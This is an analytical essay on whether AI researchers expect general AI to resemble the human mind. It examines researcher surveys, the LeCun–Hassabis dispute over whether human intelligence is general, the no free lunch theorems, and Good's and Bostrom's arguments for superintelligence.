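| Adaptability (making sense of new environments or tasks) | 83% |
| Reasoning (logical inference) | 83% |
| Planning | 70% |
| Achieving goals | 55% |
| Embodiment (being situated in a physical environment) | 23% |

The leading criteria don't mention people. The low figure for embodiment suggests that few of these researchers agree with Kelly that the body matters so much to thought. But respondents chose from a list that didn't include "works the way a human mind does". When invited to add criteria, 35 people did, and several mentioned social and emotional traits or self-awareness, which are closer to human likeness.

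Højer and colleagues also listed various animals and machines and asked which were intelligent. More respondents chose ants than chose current language models, which ranked just ahead of amoebas. An ant has very little in common with a human mind, while a language model can pass for a person in conversation. If respondents had judged intelligence by resemblance to people, more of them should have chosen language models than ants.

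Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and about 40% thought future systems built on similar technology would be. About 56% of students called the current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed.

### What "AI researchers want"

Højer and colleagues also asked about research goals, and respondents could choose more than one. Of the respondents, 72.5% chose adding to scientific knowledge and 58.1% chose creating practically useful technology. Only 16.2%, or about 49 people, chose creating intelligent technology. The team thinks even this figure may be too high, because people with a special interest in intelligence were more likely to fill in the questionnaire.

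Any sentence that begins "AI researchers want" can mislead, because someone who works on translation software or studies why networks make mistakes may have no view about general AI, let alone a plan to build it. Kelly called AGI "a commonly stated goal of AI researchers", which can be true if a sizeable minority states it, but is false if read as a description of the typical researcher.

The survey can't show what the people building the most capable systems want, though. Only 59 respondents worked in industry, and many of the others were not AI researchers in a narrow sense. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published definitions of AGI, and a few such companies have far more influence over whether anyone builds it than several hundred academics do. Kelly's claim would be easier to defend if it said that some AI researchers, including many at the leading companies, want to build AGI.

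### The AAAI survey

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers, including Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, Oren Etzioni and Rodney Brooks, wrote the report. The society also surveyed its community and got 475 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

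The best-known result, which O'Donovan and colleagues quote, is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked about priorities, 77% chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI. Because this second question was about priorities, the 77% may include many people who would like to see AGI built, but not regardless of the risks.

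Neither answer shows what kind of mind respondents had in view. Someone who thinks scaling will fail might believe that the missing ingredient is something brain-like, or something no brain has. Almost 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for "human-level reasoning" would have to be symbolic, meaning that the program works with explicit rules and logic. That is a view about engineering, and it gives only a hint of whether they expected the system to think like a person. Some symbolic programs, such as Soar, imitate human thought, but others check millions of logical combinations, which no person could do.

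AAAI let people skip topics, so the percentages can mislead. Three-quarters of those who answered the questions on embodiment agreed that it is important for the future of AI research, which seems to clash with the 23% in the survey by Højer and colleagues. But only 31% of AAAI's respondents answered those questions. Three-quarters of 31% is also about 23%, so the AAAI figure shows strong support among people already interested in the topic and leaves the opinion of the rest unknown. (The two questions were also different, since a body could be useful for research without being part of what "intelligence" means.)

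Of the same self-selected group, 80% agreed that ideas about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy would help in developing embodied AI. Respondents could agree with this without expecting the resulting AI to have a human mind.

Both surveys' judgments of current systems are now old. Nobody who answered either survey had used GPT-5, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* includes among its examples of how much can change in a year. Developers have released much stronger models since. Researchers asked today might well give different answers about whether language models are intelligent. Their views about scaling may have changed too, although recent progress has come from new training methods as well as more computing power, so it doesn't test the 76%'s prediction on its own.

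Respondents' views may already have been out of date in early 2025. Henry Kautz, a member of the AAAI panel, said in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that perceptions lagged the technology by a year or two. Researchers probably change what they mean by "intelligence" more slowly than they change their opinions of particular products.

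### How AGI became "human-like AI" in the press

Gizmodo's headline is an example of how researchers come to be credited with wanting a human-like machine. The survey question was about AGI. The article first explains AGI as "human-level intelligence", then as a machine that learns from information "as a human being would", and the headline calls it "Human-Like AI". Within a few words, the description shifts from how capable the machine is to how it works, and nothing in the survey result supports that shift.

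Other outlets did the same. Inside Telecom's *We're Taking the Wrong Road to Human-Like AI, Experts Say* went further and described researchers as warning against the pursuit of AGI "by turning models to human-like AI", as if companies had chosen human likeness as their method. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* wrote of "a truly humanlike AI". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* changed AAAI's "human-level reasoning" to "human-like reasoning". Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* avoided the mistake by describing AGI as AI that "matches or surpasses human cognition".

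In everyday English, "human-like intelligence" can just mean intelligence as good as ours, and some of these writers may have meant only that. But someone who read only the headlines could reasonably conclude that hundreds of experts had been discussing how to build a machine that thinks like a person. Kelly can't have been misled by this coverage, because he wrote his essay eight years before it.

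Experts also use "human-like" and "human-level" loosely. Subasioglu and Subasioglu insist on separating the terms, but they open their paper by writing that the desire for machines with "human-like or human-level intelligence" has guided the field since its early days. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports a 2023 canvassing in which 231 experts and analysts answered questions about AI with "human-like general intelligence". If respondents took the phrase to mean performance, their answers don't show how they thought such a system would work internally.

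### What the big surveys ask about

Most people who survey AI researchers about the future define the AI they ask about by what it can do. Bostrom helped to set this pattern. In a 2012 and 2013 poll reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided the term "human-level intelligence" because they found it elusive and thought it put people off. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human was.

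*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, kept the term but set a higher standard for it. The October 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible by 2047. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a 2026 survey of forecasters, uses a similar standard, AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

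These definitions specify only how well an AI must perform and on how wide a range of tasks, so a survey that finds widespread belief in "human-level" AI doesn't support the claim that researchers expect human-like AI.

Answers to such surveys can depend heavily on the exact wording. Grace and colleagues asked another group of the same researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The forecast for a 50% chance was 2116, almost 70 years later than the forecast for tasks, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Researchers might therefore answer a question about human-like AI differently from one about human-level AI.

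O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024 without defining AGI. Of the 4,260 whose answers they analysed, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team accepts that respondents will have understood AGI in different ways. Some of the 51% may have pictured an artificial person, and others highly capable office software.

### The closest anyone has come to asking

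In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, held a conference on machine intelligence and handed out a questionnaire. As Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, report, one question was how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered,

- 8 expected it to be extremely close to biology, as an emulated brain would be
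- 12 expected it to be substantially inspired by biology
- 12 expected it to be completely artificial, related to a brain as a plane is to a bird.

This is the best survey evidence in Kelly's favour. Twenty of the 32 respondents expected general AI to draw at least substantially on biology, and a quarter of the respondents expected something close to a copy of a biological system. The respondents also took superintelligence seriously, so they were the kind of people Kelly was arguing with.

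But it is very weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advise taking the results "with a large grain of salt", and chance could easily produce a split this uneven. Only about half of the participants worked in AI, robotics, computer science or engineering. "Substantially inspired by biology" is also vague enough to include an artificial neural network that works nothing like a brain. Twelve people chose the plane, so the participants clearly did not all assume that general AI would be built like us.

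Müller and Bostrom also asked in their poll what research might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.9% chose cognitive science, the most popular answer, compared with 39.6% for artificial neural networks and 35.5% for large datasets. Many experts in 2013 therefore expected the study of human thought to help. The systems that later came closest to general AI relied mainly on neural networks and large datasets.

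In the same poll, 29% of respondents chose whole brain emulation. Among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 46% chose it, but none of the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited authors in AI did. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses and about two-thirds of the votes for brain emulation. A critic who met only that group would have found many people who thought copying the brain was a promising route, and could easily have assumed they represented the field.

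In work published the year before Kelly's essay, Müller and Bostrom described general AI as only a long-term guiding idea for most AI research. They thought this research concentrated on specific problems and kept its distance from the cognitive sciences.

### Who answers, and what to ask them

The AGI group was so prominent in that poll partly because its members were keen to reply. Their response rate was 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited authors and 10% for members of a Greek AI association. Enthusiasm also distorts the larger surveys, though less visibly. O'Donovan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from about 4% of those invited. Højer and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and social media, so they can't calculate a response rate, and many people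 who began their survey quit at the questions about intelligence.

A low response rate matters most when people's reasons for replying are related to their answers. Researchers who think a lot about artificial minds are more likely to open an email about them, and may also hold unusual views on whether those minds will resemble ours. Collecting more responses in the same way wouldn't fix this. A smaller random sample, with repeated follow-ups to people who ignored the first email, would be more informative.

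The question itself could be short:

> Suppose engineers build an AI that does every kind of mental work at least as well as a typical adult. How closely do you expect the first such system to resemble people in (a) the steps it takes to reach its answers, (b) which tasks it is best and worst at, and (c) what it tries to achieve? For each, answer "closely", "somewhat", "hardly at all" or "no expectation". Would you change your research if you turned out to be wrong?

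The opening sentence specifies the level and breadth of the system's abilities so that nobody can take "resemble" to mean "perform as well as". The last sentence is there because an expectation isn't always an assumption. A researcher can have a hunch about future minds that doesn't affect their work.

The results should give separate figures for company researchers and people who write about superintelligence. If most of the field answered "hardly at all" but most writers on superintelligence answered "closely", Kelly would have been wrong about AI researchers but right about the people he was mainly arguing with.

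## Whether human intelligence is itself general

People who want to build general AI often use the human mind as their example of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the only example there is. Kelly thought the mistake began with this choice of example. If human minds aren't general, a machine could match a person at everything and still not be general, and the goal of "a general purpose intelligence, like our own" would be contradictory.

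### Kelly's trade-off argument

On The Technium, Kelly argues in four steps.

1. Evolution shaped the human mind to keep one species alive on this planet, so it is a very particular kind of mind.
2. Every design involves trade-offs, whether engineers or evolution produced it. Nothing can be the best in every dimension at once.
3. A mind that does everything will therefore do each thing worse than a specialist would. Kelly compares it to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well.
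4. So no single AI will do everything better than people do, although different AIs will beat us at different things.

For the last step he draws on the industrial revolution. After 200 years, machines as a group can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. What buyers want may explain this as well as what engineers can build, since a factory that needs a drill has no reason to pay for one that can also run.

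Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't follow. If specialists always beat generalists at the specialists' own tasks, then people are sure to outperform a general AI only at the tasks they specialise in. By Kelly's account, those are the tasks that kept our ancestors alive, which might include reading faces and walking over rough ground but hardly include proving theorems. A Swiss Army knife turns a screw worse than a screwdriver does, but much better than a spoon. The more specialised people are, the more tasks there should be at which even a mediocre generalist could beat them.

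### LeCun's version

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on the neural networks behind current AI, agrees with Kelly that human intelligence is not general. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that people really mean human-level AI when they talk about AGI, and that this involves a "hidden assumption that human intelligence is general". If it were general, he adds, a $30 gadget couldn't beat you at chess. LeCun thus attributes to others in his field much the same belief that Kelly attributed to them in 2017.

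LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They consider two reasons for calling human minds general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as making complex plans, moving around and thinking abstractly. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. The second is that people can train for almost any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They find this reason better, but think people adapt well only within the range of tasks evolution prepared them for.

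The main example Goldfeder and colleagues give is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Programmers can now easily write software that plays much better than he does. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it. They think we overlook such limits because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

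The chess example shows that machines outperform people at chess, but it doesn't show that people lack breadth. Sullivan reports in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* that many people in AI and neuroscience raise a similar objection, pointing out that humans are generalists compared with a calculator.

The point about blind spots is stronger, because it does concern breadth. There could be kinds of tasks that we can't do and have never thought of. Nobody can give an example of such a task, so the known cases are milder. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats use and most people don't, but people have built sonar. The argument is much stronger against the generality of an unaided human mind than against that of a human mind with tools, which has a wider range.

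Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to beat people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, since no test could cover the endless list of possible skills. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

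The goal of being able to learn anything allows for trade-offs, because a system that can learn any task may not be able to do them all at once. Someone might be able to learn any language in a year and still never speak more than ten. But software has an advantage, since an engineer can copy a program and train each copy for a different job.

The new goal is also more ambitious than human-level AI. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Kelly also started from the view that people are specialists, but he concluded that no one machine would ever do everything better than we do. Whether people are specialists therefore doesn't settle how capable a machine could become.

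Goldfeder and colleagues also make a claim similar to Kelly's, that the belief in human generality has led to several definitions of AGI "as mimicking humans". But most of the definitions they list require a system to match or outperform people, which it could do without mimicking them. Only the passage they quote from Chollet contains the words "human-like", and it goes on to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. So even AI researchers can mistake "human-level" for "human-like" when they criticise their colleagues.

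### The exchange with Hassabis

LeCun had been making this case for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him telling a Paris audience that "AGI" was a misnomer. On a podcast in December 2025, he called general intelligence "complete BS" and our feeling of being general an illusion. He argued that people are general only across the problems they can imagine, and that there are many they can't.

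Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, covers every environment a computer could simulate. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and current AI models both come close to this, but he conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning.

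They also disagreed about what chess shows. LeCun attributed humans' weakness at the game to the number of possible moves, which far exceeds what human memory can hold. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. His point about breadth is fair, since no chess program has invented a game or an aircraft.

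In their February paper, Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two terms and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a universal computer. Even if it is, they add, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither side seriously misquoted the other. Hassabis had grounds for his complaint, because LeCun was judging people against every possible problem, which is the standard for universal intelligence. But LeCun chose that standard deliberately, so Hassabis's word "confusing" is too strong. Goldfeder and colleagues report Hassabis's view accurately, including the condition about enough time and memory. They reply by describing what happens when time and memory run out, but don't mention that Hassabis had already conceded this. Both Hassabis and LeCun could be right, because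 Hassabis was talking about what a brain could learn in theory and LeCun about what it can learn in practice.

Neither standard helps much in deciding what to call general. LeCun's is so strict that nothing could meet it, while Hassabis's is so loose that a home computer from the 1980s might, since with the right program and unlimited time and memory it could also learn anything computable. In ordinary English, "general" is a matter of degree. A general store sells many kinds of goods, but not every kind. In this sense, people are more general than chess programs, and a machine could be more general than people.

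The exchange helps Kelly in one respect. Hassabis, whose company is trying to build AGI, says that brains are "extremely general", so Kelly didn't invent the belief he thinks underlies that goal. But many AI researchers, including LeCun and Yampolskiy, reject that belief, and Hassabis did not say that a general AI would have to resemble a brain in any other way.

### What the no free lunch theorem proves

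Critics of the idea of general intelligence often appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and others proved its best-known versions in the 1990s. Roughly, these show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. LeCun and his co-authors cite the theorem, and Chollet wrote in 2017 that it shows "for a fact" that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

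To see why, suppose a box holds four lamps. You test one, find that it works, and must predict whether each of the other three works. There are eight possible combinations for those three. The table shows how many correct predictions three methods would make in each case, with Y for a lamp that works and N for one that doesn't.

| The other three lamps | "Same as the first" (YYY) | "Opposite of the first" (NNN) | "They alternate" (NYN) |
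|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| YYN | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| YNY | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| YNN | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| NYY | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| NYN | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NNY | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

If all eight combinations are equally likely, every method averages 1.5 correct answers, including methods that aren't in the table. Each untested lamp works in exactly four of the eight combinations, so any guess about it is right half the time. Testing the first lamp didn't help, because it works in all eight, so the result doesn't make any of them more likely than the others.

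Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove the same thing for any number of labels in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. With k labels, every method gets (k − 1)/k of the unseen cases wrong on average. That is one half for the lamps, where k is 2, and would be three quarters if k were 4.

Now suppose each of the factory's boxes contains either four working lamps or four dead ones. "Same as the first" gets all three remaining lamps right, "They alternate" gets one, and "Opposite of the first" gets none. The methods haven't changed, but "Same as the first" now does best because it matches how the boxes are filled.

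### Why one learner can serve many fields

The theorem therefore counts against a general learner only if every possible problem is equally likely, which few people believe on reflection. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. If every sequence of colours were equally likely, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the theorems are not an argument for this assumption, which mathematicians use as a tool for proving other results.

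Mathematicians know exactly when the theorem holds for optimisation, where a program searches for the best option. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that all search methods perform equally on a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the values in any problem gives another problem in the set. A search for the highest point in a mountain range fails this condition, because shuffling the heights of every square metre would produce a field of random spikes instead of another mountain range. On a real mountain, walking uphill is a good strategy because neighbouring points have similar heights. Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

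MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that human brains work much better than those of other primates in a huge range of settings, including many that evolution never prepared them for. Astronauts could still think on the Moon because it has a great deal in common with the Earth, such as a past that is a good guide to the future. People would do badly in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past, but so would any other mind, and nobody has to build an AI for that universe.

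Real data do seem to share this kind of regularity. One way to measure it is by the length of the shortest program that could produce the data, which is also the measure Legg and Hutter use for environments. Random data can rarely be compressed much. For a long random string of ones and zeros, the chance that any program at least ten bits shorter could produce it is at most 1 in 512. But Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that neural networks could greatly compress the labels of many real datasets.

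Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a model built for one field could learn in another. They turned tables of data on subjects such as flight delays into images and trained vision networks on them. The images had no meaningful shapes, but the networks still learned real patterns. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave simple number sequences a much higher probability than complicated ones, and even untrained models of the same type favoured simple sequences. The researchers conclude that a single model can handle many fields if it can represent a wide variety of rules but is biased toward simple ones. They note that transformers, one type of network, now do tasks that once needed separate methods.

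This also weakens the argument based on the "tiny sliver" of problems that a brain can handle. Any brain or computer is limited to such a sliver, and nearly all the problems outside it have no pattern to learn. Failing at those problems, like failing to predict a fair lottery, doesn't make anyone less intelligent.

A preference for simple rules can still lead to wrong answers. Lattimore and Hutter imagine the 16 four-digit binary strings, from 0000 to 1111, where the right label for each string is its first digit. If a learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule is "always answer 0", which is wrong for the other eight. With a random selection of examples, the learner would very probably find the real rule. A general learner therefore needs varied experience as well as a regular world, and an AI that has learned only from text may have similar blind spots.

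*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) discusses a stronger result that doesn't depend on averages. Every learner fails at some task that another learner can master. Take any program that predicts the next digit in a string of ones and zeros, and write the string by always choosing the opposite of its prediction. The program will be wrong every time, while a second program that copies the first and reverses its answers will always be right. So there can't be a perfect generalist. But this argument uses a task designed to defeat the program, and a machine could fail at such tasks and still be better than people at medicine, law and engineering.

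Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks, each task gets less, and with infinitely many tasks the share falls to almost nothing. This assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the others, but someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for history, cooking and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, but point out that training a network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, and no theorem determines it in advance.

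### Do the limits of brains apply to machines?

In *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, a 2017 essay from The Intrinsic Perspective supporting Kelly, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel noted that the theorem was not enough, because it counts every possible problem regardless of how likely each one is. He instead proposed a looser "No Free Lunch principle", under which getting better at one thing tends to make a mind or an organism worse at something else.

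Hoel argues mainly by analogy with evolution. He imagines a "superorganism" that resists heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survives more than a tardigrade and hunts better than a pack of orcas. He thinks nobody could build such a creature, though anyone can describe it, and that the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, moves with agility, bluffs at poker, tells a funny story and plans world domination. Specialists would beat it at each of these.

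Felten pointed out in his reply to Kelly, though, that a superintelligence need only outperform people. A reader commenting on Hoel's essay compared his reasoning to saying that no machine can be superhumanly fast because speed has a limit. That limit is the speed of light, and aircraft are still much faster than runners.

Hoel's evidence from AI is also out of date. He cited the difficulty of getting a network trained for one task to do another, and a study in which no game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. In a later note he acknowledged that single systems can now do many tasks well, and said he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

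The blogger Kaura answered both Kelly and Hoel in 2017, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepts that every mind faces trade-offs, but argues that the ones we know about mostly come from biology:

- A brain uses a lot of energy for an animal that has to find its own food, and it has to get rid of the heat.
- A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which can't get much wider in a species that walks upright.
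- Smaller neurons would allow faster communication, but ours are already close to the size at which random misfiring becomes a problem.
- Signals travel slowly between distant parts of the brain, so a larger brain isn't always a better one.

A data centre's size isn't limited by birth, and its owners can buy more of the energy and cooling it needs. They can't buy an infinite amount, so machines will have limits too. Kaura expects these limits to matter only once machines are far ahead of us, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the weaknesses of brains.

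Kaura also argues that evolution did not select people mainly for solving technical problems. Our ancestors lived in groups, where being likeable could be as useful as being right, because a popular person could rely on other people's intelligence. An AI could do without many of our social and bodily skills and use the capacity for something else. It might also be able to change its trade-offs from one task to the next. If a good memory sometimes gets in the way of creativity, an engineer might design a program that can switch it off when necessary, which a person can't do.

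Kaura also argues, less convincingly, that if mental abilities traded off against each other, people who are good at one kind of thinking should be bad at another. Instead, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. But trade-offs could still exist. People with expensive houses often have expensive cars too, because some people have more money, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car. Similarly, some people may have healthier brains that are better at most things, and each brain may still face trade-offs.

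Some limits apply to every mind, whatever it is made of. Another reader pointed out under Kaura's post that sorting a long list takes a minimum number of steps, and that nobody can learn more from noisy data than the data contain. Because these limits apply to people too, they don't protect us.

Hoel's remaining claim is that specialists will always outcompete a generalist. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post that takes this possibility seriously, replies that someone could build a good generalist by connecting specialists. Some large AI models already work a little like this, sending each request to specialised parts of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues, who describe this design, count it as a victory for specialisation. In a sense it is, but the user still deals with one system that can do many things, much as a patient deals with one hospital. An AI would need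 extra memory and computing power to cover so many tasks, just as a hospital needs extra staff and administration. The trade-off therefore still exists, but a rich enough company can choose to pay for the extra resources.

### Generalists and specialists in 2026

Recent results give some support to each side. In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by an unreleased version of Claude, its general-purpose model, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in operator theory. The question was whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed an operation that doesn't, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) by Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

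General-purpose models have also decoded old ciphers. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Specialised models lead in hurricane forecasting and protein research. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind weather model whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as their main example of what specialisation can achieve. LeCun says that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentions a hope that more generic models will come later.

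None of these results directly tests Kelly's claim that a generalist can't outperform a specialist. A proper test would give a general system and a specialised one the same task and the same resources. Claude succeeded where human experts in operator theory had not, but according to Kelly, human minds evolved for other purposes. A program built only for operator theory might have done even better. The hurricane model beat other weather models, not a general-purpose model trained on the same data.

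The results count against Kelly's Swiss Army knife comparison if he meant that a general system must be mediocre at everything, because a mediocre mathematician doesn't settle a famous problem. But his prediction that no one machine will do everything better than we do hasn't failed so far. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, thinks AI reasoning keeps getting more general but AI still can't learn from experience. That would be a serious gap by the measure Goldfeder and colleagues prefer, which is how fast a system learns. But it could be one that engineers haven't filled yet, and nobody has shown that a trade-off causes it.

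The cipher shows another advantage of generality, which the trade-off argument leaves out. A program designed for Napoleonic ciphers might well have beaten GPT-6 Astra, but someone would have had to build it first, and few people would do that for one letter. Hurricanes cause enough damage to justify a specialised model, but most tasks, like deciphering the letter, are too small to justify one.

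## Whether superintelligence would have to resemble human intelligence

If every AI researcher wrongly expected general AI to resemble the human mind, their mistake would damage the case for superintelligence only if the case relied on that expectation. I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom, who made the best-known versions of the case, both mention people often, but mostly as the standard a superintelligence would have to exceed.

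### Good's argument

Good made his argument in a short passage from 1965, which Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, quotes in full. It has four steps.

1. Suppose someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine could design even better machines.
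4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

The argument refers to people only in its first and last steps, both times as a level of performance. No step depends on how the machine works or on whether it has human strengths and weaknesses. The definition is stricter than the argument needs, because a machine that designed computers and software better than any engineer could start the same process even if it couldn't understand a joke.

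The last step of Good's argument is the weakest. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but the passage gives no reason to expect the gains to stay large. If each new machine improves on the one before by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, progress levels off about 21% above the starting point. This problem is unrelated to whether the machines resemble humans.

In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. He thought it would probably contain a vast network of artificial neurons, and joked that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." Good (1962) had been more cautious in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, writing only that a brain-like structure "may be necessary" if clever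 programming wasn't enough. He imagined training such a machine much as parents train a baby.

Good, one founder of the idea, held a version of the view that Kelly's critics say nobody holds. But his view was about how engineers would build the first machine, and the four steps would work just as well if they built it in a completely different way. He declined to guess what principles the later machines would use, since other machines would design them.

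### Bostrom's premises

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is harder to summarise because it often lists considerations without stating what follows from them, a complaint made in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*. The table reconstructs the book's main premises.

| Premise | Where people come in | Does it need a human-like machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence | They set the level and breadth of ability | No, but the human brain is evidence that it is possible |
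| Machines can go far beyond that level | Their brains are the comparison | No, it relies on machines differing from brains |
| A machine that is good enough at AI research can improve itself | Human researchers are the ones to match | No |
| A machine that is far enough ahead could gain great power | Its rivals are everyone else combined | No |

Whether such a machine would be dangerous also depends on its goals, which are the subject of a separate dispute.

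The premise about surpassing human level comes closest to contradicting the view Kelly attributes to believers. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, Bostrom bases this premise on differences between computers and brains. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Engineers can also copy a program as often as they like, edit it without damaging it, and perhaps let the copies share memories. A machine so similar to us that it lacked these advantages would be a worse candidate for superintelligence.

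The human brain serves mainly as evidence that human-level AI is possible. Bostrom considers it strong evidence because engineers could in principle use a brain as a template, but he doesn't conclude that they will. In 2014 he thought AI could develop like flight, which people achieved by a method unlike a bird's, or like fire, which they first mastered by copying natural fires.

His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) relied more on the brain. It argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and of how soon neuroscientists would understand enough to help programmers imitate the brain's methods. Errors in those estimates would change the date but would not make superintelligence any less possible.

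### Five routes

Bostrom describes five ways in which superintelligence might arise, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists.

| Route | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Software, with or without ideas from the brain |
| Whole brain emulation | A scan of one person's brain |
| Biological enhancement | Living people, improved by genetics or other means |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Living people, connected to computers |
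| Networks and organisations | Many people working together better |

Four of the five routes to superintelligence start from human brains, which seems to support Kelly, but Bostrom thought the fifth, AI, would probably produce it first. He considered brain-computer interfaces an unlikely source of superintelligence and expected biological enhancement to produce only fairly weak forms of it. Superintelligence also needs only one route to work, so the case holds even if every route that starts from a brain fails.

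Bostrom's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, divides the AI route into three approaches. One borrows principles from the brain, another derives a design from mathematics and makes little or no use of biology, and a third relies on enormous computing power. He preferred the mathematical approach because its designers would have to understand what they were building. Today's language models don't fit neatly into any of the three, since they combine a network loosely inspired by the brain with huge amounts of computing and human writing.

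AIXI, which Bostrom also mentions, is an extreme example of a design not modeled on humans. It is a mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computable world consistent with what it has seen so far, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run it, because it would need a physically impossible amount of computing power. But it shows that a superintelligent agent can be defined without reference to human intelligence.

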